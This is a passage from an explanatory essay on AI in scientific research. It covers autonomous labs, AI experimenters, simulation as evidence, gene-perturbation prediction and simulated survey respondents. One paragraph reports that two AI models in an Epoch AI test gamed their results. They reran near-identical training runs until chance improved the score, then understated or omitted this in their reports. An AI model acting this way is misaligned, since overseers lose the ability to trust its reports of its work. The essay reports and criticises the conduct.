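They also criticised how the software fitted calculated patterns to the measured ones. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the fitting was at the level of a complete novice. More seriously, the lab mainly looked for confirmation that the target was present. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must also test whether known compounds could explain the pattern. If known compounds explain it equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, however good the fit looks.

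Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, published extra data in reply. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The team later reanalyzed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked their work. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues confirm 36 of the 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive. They had removed one further compound because it was in the training data by mistake. They explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

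The count of 36 successes differs from the critics' count of zero discoveries partly because the corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it yields either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. The critics would call many of those disordered versions known materials. Some disagreement remains about what certain powders contain, but the critics were largely right about novelty. The robots had mixed and baked hundreds of samples without much trouble, and the weak point was interpreting the measurements.

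Researchers have since worked on that weak point. A program called *Dara* (2025) considers several combinations of compounds that might explain a pattern and ranks them by how well they fit. Fei and colleagues (2026) used it in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, for which the A-Lab made 1,035 samples. The lab failed to recover 26 as powder, and the researchers excluded nine more because the analysis was poor. Human experts then evaluated Dara's identifications for the remaining 1,000. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of the field, recommends also checking products with a second, independent kind of measurement.

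Independence matters because automation can repeat an error as easily as a correct result. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), AI agents searched a shared database and arrived at the same outstanding material, whose database entry was chemically impossible. At least ten agents noticed oddities, such as bare copper atoms or a very low density, but took them as the reason for the excellent performance. One agent correctly calculated that the copper centres had an unbalanced charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that weren't in the file. More agents or search strategies would not have removed the error from the database.

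### Faster laboratories

Automated experiments work best on problems where results can be measured clearly and quickly. In 2026 OpenAI connected an AI agent to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a company in Boston, to make proteins in a mixture of cell components without growing living cells. The agent proposed mixtures, the robots tested them, and the agent used the results to plan the next round. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the system ran more than 36,000 different reactions and reduced the cost of producing protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. The results were easy to interpret because the amount of protein and the price of the ingredients are both easy to measure.

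Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, works on a larger scale. Its robots run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, treating cells in plates with 1,536 tiny wells and photographing them from several angles. AI then analyses the images for possible drug targets. Several of the company's drug candidates have reached clinical trials, which robots cannot run at that rate. The A-Lab now completes its cycles about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but it still messages a graduate student when a rack jams, even at night.

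Speed may not be the main constraint on important discoveries. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for science, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence rather than the number of experiments. He has a commercial interest in that view, but it raises a fair question about how well AI chooses and interprets experiments.

### How good is AI as an experimenter?

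Research on AI is a convenient place to test whether automated experiments can produce missing observations, because the experiments can run entirely on a computer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated the thinking from the programming. The AI model under test described experiments in words, and a second AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single graphics processor and reported back. Each attempt at one of the eight research tasks had 40 hours of processor time. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison.

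The best experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result can skip that experiment and save the computing for ones whose outcome is uncertain, which is the information-gain rule in practice. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model's error was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the minimum that random variation allows.

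The tasks had fast scoring with little noise, which most research lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the estimated efficiency of two models fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than people at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated a run to check. None of the 540 AI submissions the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either, so this result is better evidence about the tasks than about a difference between people and machines.

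Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a harder test by the research group Epoch AI, which asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of processor time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

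Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though they recognized in their logs that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out.

Reporting only the best run can destroy most of an experiment's value as evidence. Suppose a useless method beats the baseline by luck in 5% of runs and a good one beats it in 80%. One success in one run then has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of the method being good. If the experimenter makes 20 independent runs and reports only the best, a useless method will beat the baseline at least once 64% of the time, and a good one almost always will. The ratio falls to about 1.6, but a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 runs will still think it is 16.

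Newer models also fell short of the human method, even though their training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, without citing its source. These systems therefore still have difficulty carrying out good ideas, not just coming up with them.

AI agents have done no better on open-ended questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach.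 Still, the pattern matches Epoch AI's. AI is already an excellent experimenter when it quickly gets a trustworthy score, but it is unreliable when it has to decide for itself what counts as success. The models are improving fast, so that weakness may not last long.

### The part of the time that AI cannot shorten

A perfect experimenter would still have to wait for results. Let k be the factor by which AI speeds up the work of designing, running and analysing a study. Then

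total time = work/k + waiting

Suppose a study takes 4 years of work and 8 years of follow-up. If AI makes the work a hundred times faster, the 4 years shrink to about two weeks, and the total falls from 12 years to just over 8. The whole project is then only about one and a half times faster, and speeding up the work further could save at most those remaining two weeks.

In medicine, for example, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein target and to design rentosertib, the drug that acts on it. Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Half of patients with this progressive scarring of the lungs die within three to four years. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in an earlier trial with 71 patients, on average, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks,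 while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

Twelve weeks is short for a disease that lasts years, so the company has to run a longer trial. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. It plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and follow each for 52 weeks. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years under favourable conditions. AI may well shorten recruitment, paperwork and analysis, but it cannot shorten the 52 weeks of follow-up, because doctors want to know what the drug does over a year.

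Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered such limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, who are of little use once the planes run out. An online simulator based on the essay, *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, lists five things that can run out or get in the way:

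- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody can generate at once.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex.
- People may resist a change, or the process may be unable to do without them.
- Physical laws set hard limits.

Amodei expects intelligence to make most of these limits avoidable over time, except physical laws. The obvious ways to reduce waiting are to enrol more subjects, measure them more precisely and run trials side by side.

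These do help when an effect begins early but is too small to notice. Suppose a treatment's benefit grows steadily from the first day, and a trial with 1,000 subjects would need 8 years to detect it. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of subjects, n. If s is the year in which the effect begins, the time until detection is

t = s + 8 × √(1,000/n)

With s = 0, a trial with 4,000 subjects needs 4 years and one with 16,000 needs 2. Halving the random scatter in the results, for instance with a better instrument, has the same effect as quadrupling the number of subjects. An AI that finds and follows patients cheaply could therefore save years by making larger trials affordable.

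If the benefit instead begins in year 6 and then grows at the same rate, the three trials take 14, 10 and 8 years. No trial can take less than 6 years, however many subjects it has, because until then the treated and untreated groups do equally well and additional subjects don't change the odds. Even if California enrolled every 4-year-old in a trial of preschool, the trial would provide no direct evidence about earnings four years later, because 8-year-olds have test scores but no earnings.

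Running trials in parallel helps when the questions are independent, but often one result determines what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster of computers only allows more experiments in each round. If a project needs r rounds and each takes w years to give a result, the total wait is r × w years, and choosing experiments better can shorten it by reducing r. If the 8 years consist of four two-year studies, and a better sequence needs only two, the wait falls to 4 years. If they are a single follow-up of the same patients, r is already 1, so choosing experiments better can't shorten the wait.

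### Where automation closes a gap

Automation suited Ginkgo's protein reactions because robots could change the ingredients at will, results came back soon enough to guide the next round, a failed mixture did not prevent another attempt, and there was no ethical or safety reason to forbid the experiments. Questions that lack one of these conditions are much harder to answer this way. Astronomers can't alter dark energy, adult earnings take decades to appear, laboratories can't rerun a treaty, and some experiments would be wrong or too dangerous.

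How quick a response must be depends on the deadline. Bisht and colleagues point out that an attempt to make a new material can take months and gives a result that people still have to interpret. Months are tolerable for a battery company and often acceptable for a state planning its budget, but they may be too long for a patient with failing lungs. California could randomly assign classrooms to two reading programmes this autumn, let AI design the materials and mark the tests, and know by next summer which classes read better.

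## Does a simulation give new evidence about the world?

When an experiment would take too long or do too much harm, researchers often simulate it instead. A simulation can cover decades in an afternoon, and its results look much like laboratory data. Philosophers have argued for over twenty years about whether those results are evidence. Generative AI complicates the argument because it can fill in missing observations without anyone writing down the assumptions behind them.

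### A ball thrown upwards

Suppose someone throws a ball straight up at 30 metres per second and wants to know how high it will go. Gravity and air resistance both slow it down. If v is the speed and k is a number that depends on the ball's size, weight and surface, then the speed lost per second is

slowing = 9.8 + k × v²

To simulate the throw, we need the starting speed, a value for k (say 0.01) and a time step (say a tenth of a second). At the start, the ball slows at a rate of 9.8 + 0.01 × 900 = 18.8 metres per second per second. After the first step, its speed is 30 − 1.88 = 28.12 metres per second, and it has risen about 3 metres. The computer repeats the calculation with each new speed until the ball stops rising, at a height of 33.5 metres.

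Part of that answer is approximation error, because the ball slows down throughout each step, not only at the end. Halving the step length gives 33.0 metres, and with ever shorter steps the answer settles at 32.6. More computing removes this kind of error.

Shorter steps do not correct an error in k. If the true value is 0.005, a real ball will rise 37.8 metres, but the simulation will still give 32.6. Nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake, because k was one of the assumptions.

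We could run the simulation with both values and get both heights, but we would have to throw the ball and measure its height to find out which value is right. The simulation is still useful, because without it we wouldn't know that a measured height of about 37 metres favours the lower value. Similarly, Einstein's calculation showed which theory the old observations of Mercury favoured.

### Inference and contact with the world

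Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* that people can learn about the world in only two relevant ways. Discovery requires contact with the world through observation or experiment, while inference transforms knowledge people already have. A simulation makes no new contact with the system it models, so it must be inference.

They defend this view for what looks like the hardest case, Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers and can give a different result on every run. One of their examples estimates π/4 (about 0.7854) by averaging a formula over random numbers. Two runs with 100 numbers gave 0.816 and 0.773, and two with 10,000 gave 0.785 and 0.787. The answer would be practically the same whether the random numbers came from a roulette wheel, a Geiger counter or a few lines of code, so we learn nothing new about the wheel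 or the counter from the run. The numbers only need to be evenly spread, which the researchers made sure of beforehand.

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, describes a simulation as an argument that a computer carries out, and its conclusion can teach something new to people who already accepted all the premises. In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, Beisbart (2017) adds that an experimenter has to intervene on a system and then observe that same system. A cosmologist who changes the starting distribution of matter in a simulated universe has not intervened on the real universe or observed it. Beisbart suggests that simulations resemble experiments because they often model experiments that someone could perform.

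Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, explains that contact with the world lets facts the experimenters don't know affect the result. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden reported firing positively charged alpha particles at very thin gold foil. Some of the particles bounced almost straight back. Nobody knew at the time how positive charge was distributed inside an atom, but the charge in the gold atoms affected the particles anyway.

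A programmer in 1909 with unlimited computing power, but only the knowledge Geiger and Marsden had, would have to specify where the charge is to get any scattering pattern. She could try several distributions, but she couldn't tell which of the resulting patterns real gold produces. In Roush's phrase, simulation is "always one step behind", because the simulator needs more background knowledge than the experimenter to answer the same question.

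The Perry Preschool trial had the same advantage. Weikart and his colleagues could compare what the two groups later earned without a theory of how preschool affects earnings. An economist who simulates the programme has to specify how much preschool changes a child's skills, how long the change lasts and what employers will pay for those skills.

Roush attaches two conditions to this advantage. Something unknown must affect the answer, and the sample must belong to a kind whose members share that unknown feature. Gold atoms meet the second condition almost perfectly. Human livers don't all respond alike to a drug, so a drug trial may support conclusions only about a narrower group, such as men aged 40 to 55. Two things can look alike or be made of the same material without sharing the unknown feature. Green jadeite looks more like green nephrite than like lavender jadeite, but lavender jadeite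 is the better guide to its density. Roush accepts that a simulation is as good as an experiment if nothing unknown affects the answer.

### What the philosophers disagree about

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, thinks we should stop ranking studies by whether they are experiments or simulations. Her main example is an experiment in which the biologist Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving in flasks since 1988. Researchers have drawn two very different conclusions from it. Mutation rates in three of the populations rose about a hundredfold, and the researchers inferred that the same mechanism might operate in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Cell size also increased in sudden steps, and they suggested that a similar process might explain bursts of change in the fossil record.

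The first inference relies on the close relationship between the bacteria in the flasks and those outside. The second is about unspecified organisms that died long ago, so it has to rely on similar conditions, such as a constant environment and rare beneficial mutations. Both inferences come from the same experiment, and we cannot tell how far to trust either just from knowing that it was an experiment.

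Parke also argues that simulations can surprise the people who write them. In a program called Avida, digital organisms copy themselves and compete for computing resources. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that had improved. The population kept adapting anyway. The organisms had evolved to perform worse when they received the inputs used in the test, so improved mutants escaped deletion.

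Roush reports that the philosopher Wendy Parker notes that a simulation of the weather can be a better guide than any physical model we can build, even one made of the same stuff as the weather. Roush answers that Parker is comparing the simulation only with experiments that are possible today. A full experiment on the weather would still be better if anyone could do it.

Philosophers disagree about this less than the titles of their papers suggest. Beisbart and Norton accept that simulations can produce new knowledge, and Roush does not dispute that they can be surprising. Parke grants that people can build good simulations only because of what they have learned from observation and experiment. They still disagree about whether the label "experiment" is informative before we look at a study's details.

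As Roush argues, the label is informative when an unknown feature of the world affects the answer and the sample shares that feature. But anyone choosing between two actual studies still needs Parke's advice, because an experiment on the wrong kind of sample can be worse than a well-tested simulation.

Roush's practical reason for distinguishing simulations from experiments is that people who treat them as interchangeable may pay for the cheaper simulation and stop asking questions that only an experiment could answer. One of her examples is the proposal to destroy the last official stocks of the smallpox virus. Destroying them would reduce the risk of an outbreak, but it would also rule out every experiment whose result depends on something we don't yet know about the virus.

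Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, rely heavily on simulation. *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy* (2021) uses their practice to derive seven requirements that a simulation must meet before it can stand in for an experiment. But the paper concludes that it is unfounded to claim that simulation and measurement have equal standing.

### Evidence that other evidence exists

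The rest of the dispute is largely about the word "evidence". Sceptics call a simulation's output a prediction, which is something we seek evidence for. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn summarise a middle position that Parker proposed in 2022. Parker argued that the output can be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. It can give new knowledge to someone who cannot see that other evidence or doesn't know how to interpret it.

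Suppose an engineer measures k for a ball in a wind tunnel, runs the simulation and tells the manager of an indoor stadium that the ball will not reach the 35-metre roof. The manager has never seen the measurements and could not do the calculation. If the engineer is competent, she is more likely to report this when it is true than when it is false, so her report is evidence for the manager. The output adds nothing for the engineer, because she already has the measurements and has worked out what they imply.

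The manager could mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Suppose the measurements have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the ball missing the roof, and the prior odds are even. If he hears about the measurements from one colleague and the simulation from another, he may multiply 4 by 4 and get odds of 16 to 1. The simulation relied on those measurements, so the odds should be 4 to 1.

### AlphaPot and the missing handle

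Generative models are harder to classify, because nobody gives them a formula like the one for the ball. Khosrowi and Finn discuss IberianVoxel, a system that fills in the missing parts of broken Iberian pottery to produce three-dimensional models. One neural network generates shapes, and a second checks whether they look like scans of real pots. Archaeologists rated the reconstructions between good and very good.

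Khosrowi and Finn then imagine a much stronger system, AlphaPot. Its developers train it on a huge collection of pot scans by hiding parts of each pot and having it fill them in. It also does well on pots outside this collection whose full shape the developers know. An archaeologist then scans a broken pot whose missing pieces would help her work out where and when it was made. AlphaPot gives her a detailed model of the whole pot. Is this model evidence, or only a hypothesis about what the pot looked like?

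They argue that the reconstruction is at least higher-order evidence. The archaeologist may not have access to the training scans, or may not know how thousands of other pots bear on this one. She can learn from a well-tested system's reconstruction that those pots, taken together, support a particular shape.

Their argument for something more begins with how AlphaPot differs from an ordinary simulation. Scientists build climate models largely from known physical equations, but there are no accepted equations for Iberian pottery. AlphaPot has to find patterns in the scans, and some of these patterns may be too subtle or scattered for any expert to notice.

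One objection is that those regularities were in the training data all along. Khosrowi and Finn reply that this depends on what a pattern is. On one view, a pattern consists of facts that are there whether or not anyone recognises them. On another, a pattern exists only once a person or system divides the material into features and relates them to each other. If the second view is right, AlphaPot produces something new, and even an expert who had every scan could learn from it. Khosrowi and Finn call this "synthetic evidence" and present the argument as a sketch.

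The argument shows that a reconstruction could be new to every living expert. But on either view of patterns, the data-processing inequality applies, so the output cannot contain more information about the broken pot than the fragment and the training data together.

Suppose 90% of pots with a certain kind of neck had two handles, and the surviving fragment gives no other clue. AlphaPot will probably add two handles. That is a sensible guess, but it can't help establish whether this particular potter departed from the usual style, because AlphaPot would add two handles either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Digging up the missing piece would answer the question. Khosrowi and Finn point out that such systems can often provide the less probable alternatives too, so the archaeologist would at least know that one such pot in ten did not have two handles.

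### Testing predictions about genes

AlphaPot's reconstructions deserve attention only because the system did well on pots whose shape the developers knew. In this kind of test, called validation, researchers compare a method's output with real observations that they withheld from the method. Validation can therefore reveal errors that a simulation or a generative model would never reveal by itself.

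Cell biology shows why validation needs care. Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a gene, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are far too many combinations to test, so researchers have trained large AI models on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. The data came from an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from the effects of all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated the test with five random divisions of the pairs.

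For comparison, they used a method that adds the effects of changing each gene alone. If raising gene A's activity increases a third gene's activity by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale, and raising gene B's increases it by 2, the method predicts an increase of 3 when both are raised. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this method, which uses no data on pairs.

Adding the separate effects of two genes cannot predict interactions, where the genes together do something that those effects would not suggest. A sophisticated model would be most useful in these cases, but none of the models was better at finding interactions than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

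The models also failed to consistently beat simple methods at predicting the effects of single genes that were missing from their training data. The best method was a simple linear model trained on perturbations in a different type of cell. Training on large collections of ordinary cells helped only a little. This fits Roush's argument, since observing undisturbed cells leaves much unknown about how they respond to interference. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

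### Have newer models caught up?

Newer models have had some success. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports a model that beat all its competitors on nearly all measures in two large datasets and came second in a smaller one. *OCCAM* (November 2026) reports a model that told perturbations apart better than every simple baseline in all three cell-line tests. However, that model came first in only five of the 12 total comparisons once the simple baselines were included. On one type of cell, measured with a different technique, all five deep-learning models had errors in predicted gene activity at least ten times as large as those from using the average of untreated cells as the prediction.

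Other recent results are less favourable. *Systema* found that three established methods performed about as well as simple averages on ten datasets. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear method beat every deep-learning variant tested on one widely used dataset.

Some of the disagreement is about how to measure performance. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that certain measures reward a method for predicting an uninformative average, which would make simple baselines look better than they are. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, note that rankings change with the measure, the choice of genes and how researchers split the data. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question unsettled. The best models of late 2026 beat simple methods on some measures, but not reliably enough for a biologist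 to skip the experiment.

### When does success on known cases carry over to new ones?

A good score on withheld cases supports a prediction about a new case only if the new case resembles them in the ways that affect the outcome. Suppose a method is right in 95% of ordinary cases and 45% of unusual ones, and ordinary cases make up 90% of the test. Its overall score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. Someone who relies on that score for an unusual case will expect 90% accuracy, but the method is right in only 45% of such cases.

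*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with nine models of how cells respond to perturbations. The first test used cancer cell lines withheld at random. Some of these closely resembled lines in the training data, so a second test used lines chosen to be less similar. The overall correlation between predicted and observed changes fell by only 3%, but the overlap between the predicted and observed lists of the 50 most responsive genes fell by 21%. The models would have seemed to cope well with unfamiliar cells if judged by the correlation alone.

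The same thing happened with withheld pairs of genes, which the models had never seen together. Among the genes that responded most strongly, the models got the direction of the change wrong about 23% of the time when both genes in the pair had appeared somewhere in the training data, 29% when only one had, and 36% when neither had.

A method can also succeed on one question and fail on another about the same case. In tests on unfamiliar drugs, two of the models correctly predicted the direction of about 81% of the significant changes, but the changes they predicted were on average less than a third of the true size. Those models might help identify which genes a drug suppresses, but would be a poor guide to the dose.

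It is often hard to know which known cases a new one resembles. *The Delta Gap* tested a method that predicts the effect of a new perturbation by averaging the effects of similar known ones. When a deep-learning model's predictions were used to select the similar ones, the method's results had a correlation of 0.21 with the observed changes. When the researchers used the true result to select them, which is impossible in real use, the correlation rose to 0.59. Much of the useful information was therefore already in the known cases, but the model's predictions were a poor guide to which of them to use.

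AlphaPot would face this problem too. Its developers know the full shape only of pots that survived intact or that someone could piece back together. If people buried fine pots in graves and threw everyday ones on rubbish heaps, the intact pots may be mostly fine ones and the fragments mostly everyday ones. A high score on the intact pots would then be weak evidence that AlphaPot can reconstruct the everyday ones. Finding a few complete everyday pots and testing AlphaPot on them would reveal the problem, but hiding more pieces of the intact pots wouldn't.

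Biologists are in a better position because they can usually run the experiment. The 19,264 genes measured in the gene-pair data could form about 186 million pairs, far more than any laboratory could test. A model that identifies promising pairs even slightly better than chance could save a lot of work, and experiments on those pairs will show where it is wrong.

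## Can simulated people and synthetic data replace a trial?

Tests on people are harder to arrange than tests on cells because they cost more, take longer, and may require some patients to go without a treatment. Researchers have therefore begun using language models to answer in place of volunteers, and drug companies use computer models to predict how patients would fare on a placebo.

### Writing a person into a prompt

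To simulate a respondent, a researcher writes a description of a person into the model's prompt, adds a survey question and tells the model to answer as that person would. The simplest descriptions are demographic, for example a 52-year-old Republican woman from Ohio who left school at 18. Richer ones contain a real person's answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of a long interview. Researchers call a simulation of one real person a digital twin. To simulate an experiment, they show some of the simulated people the treatment, such as a persuasive message, and the others a neutral text, then compare the two groups' average answers.

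Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of description in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the survey and the games, which showed how consistent their responses were.

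The first version of the study reported that simulations based on the interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did. The current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

| Basis for predicting a person's survey answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
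| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based on demographic descriptions did hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer, while those based on the richer material closed more than half of the remaining gap. The richer material didn't help with the economic games, where no simulation predicted individual choices better than the sample average did. This was partly because the simulated players stayed closer than real people to the choices that earned the most money.

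### Predicting the results of experiments

The best-known test on experiments is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 476 effects and about 105,000 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each experiment's materials. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

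The version that *Nature* published in July 2026, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, adds that the predicted effects were systematically too large. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, they were about twice the true size. A correlation does not reveal this error. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. The model would correctly pick the best message, but it would mislead anyone deciding whether that message is worth its cost. The correlations were also lower for 15 megastudies (very large studies that test many treatments at once), although pooled expert forecasts were no better than the model's.

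The exaggeration persists in newer models. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 based on demographics overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by 4.9. Five experiments are too few to say how large the error usually is.

Language models also tend to produce effects where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 156 published studies. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. If both figures held for the same model, a simulated effect would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

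### Why averages are easier than individuals

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares people's responses with those of their digital twins on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, across 19 new studies. The team, based mainly at Columbia University, invited participants who had already answered more than 500 questions.

The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.746 for a model given only a demographic description, 0.734 for a model given no description, and 0.629 for random answers. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results overall.

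Park and colleagues got better results with personal information, perhaps because they mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes. The Columbia studies often asked about situations unlike anything in the twins' records. A test of reactions to social media posts produced a result closer to Columbia's. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports that 27 models predicted the reactions of 1,511 Serbian adults with an average accuracy of 70.7%. Always guessing the most common response would have scored about 79.3%.

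These results are compatible with GPT-4's success on experiments. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 50 to 54 on a 100-point scale, while people within each group differ with a standard deviation of 25 points. A model would get the effect exactly right if it answered 50 for everyone who hasn't read the message and 54 for everyone who has. It would still be off by about 20 points for the typical person and couldn't distinguish people within a group. Because personal differences largely cancel out in an average, a model can learn from a huge amount of text how Americans tend to react to an argument without knowing much about any one of them.

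Simulations can also produce realistic individual answers but the wrong effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 climate messages and exercises. The models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple regressions did, but their errors in the average effects were about twice as large. Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best matched individuals in the control group, as someone without experimental results would have to do. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

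The errors were largest for behaviour. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated with taking action at only 0.11, but in one model's simulated data the correlation was 0.39. The simulated people seemed to act on their opinions more than real people do. Li and Ji used small models that are well behind the best of late 2026, so newer ones may make smaller errors, but a researcher who checks only individual answers would miss any errors in the correlations between them.

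### Had the model already read the results?

A correlation of 0.85 would mean little if GPT-4's training data included reports of the experiments. Hewitt and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that were not yet public when the training data ended, and the correlation remained high. Researchers can also record the predictions before collecting data. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes a study in which GPT-4 made its predictions months before the participants answered.

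Another check is to redesign a famous experiment. People tend to keep whichever option is preselected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The Columbia twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the twins were probably drawing on published accounts of the classic version.

These checks show that a model isn't recalling particular results, but an unpublished experiment may still test a familiar idea. Psychologists have studied fairness, threats and group loyalty for decades, and a model can use that literature to predict a new study on any of them. Success on unpublished studies is therefore good evidence that a model can predict similar experiments, but weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of an intervention that lacks such a literature.

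### Correcting predictions with a few measured people

Researchers don't have to choose between trusting the simulated answers and discarding them. They can measure some real people, find out how wrong the predictions are on average, and subtract that error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. In its simplest form, with N predictions and n measured people,

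corrected average = average of the N predictions + average of (measured answer − prediction) for the n people

Suppose a city wants to know how strongly its residents support a road toll, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model predicts the answers of 10,000 residents from their census details, and its predictions average 61. The city then surveys 100 other residents chosen at random, and their answers average 9 points lower than the model's predictions for them. The corrected estimate is 61 − 9 = 52. If the model's predictions had been 30 points too high on average, the survey would have shown a gap of about 30 points, and subtracting that gap would have corrected the error.

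The method can therefore work with an inaccurate model, but only if the people measured are a fair sample of the population the predictions describe. If only drivers answered the survey, the city would be correcting for the model's error about drivers, not its error about the whole population.

Accuracy determines how much the predictions help. Let σ² be the variance of people's answers. The average of 100 answers has a sampling variance of σ²/100. Now take an ideal case in which the model's predictions explain 64% of the variance and leave 36% unexplained. The corrected average then has a variance of

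0.64σ²/N + 0.36σ²/100

The first term is the uncertainty from having only N predictions, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second depends only on the measured people. With unlimited predictions, the variance is 0.36σ²/100, or about σ²/278, so the 100 measured people give an estimate as precise as about 278 would without predictions. With a thousand predictions, the equivalent number is about 236, with ten thousand it is about 273, and with a million it is about 278.

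*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same relationship as a rule of thumb, in which the number of people a study needs falls by roughly the share of the variance that the model explains. Explaining 64% of the variance requires a correlation of 0.8 between predictions and answers. The Columbia twins' average correlation of 0.20 explains about 4%, so adding their predictions to a study of 100 people would make it only about as precise as a study of 104 people without them.

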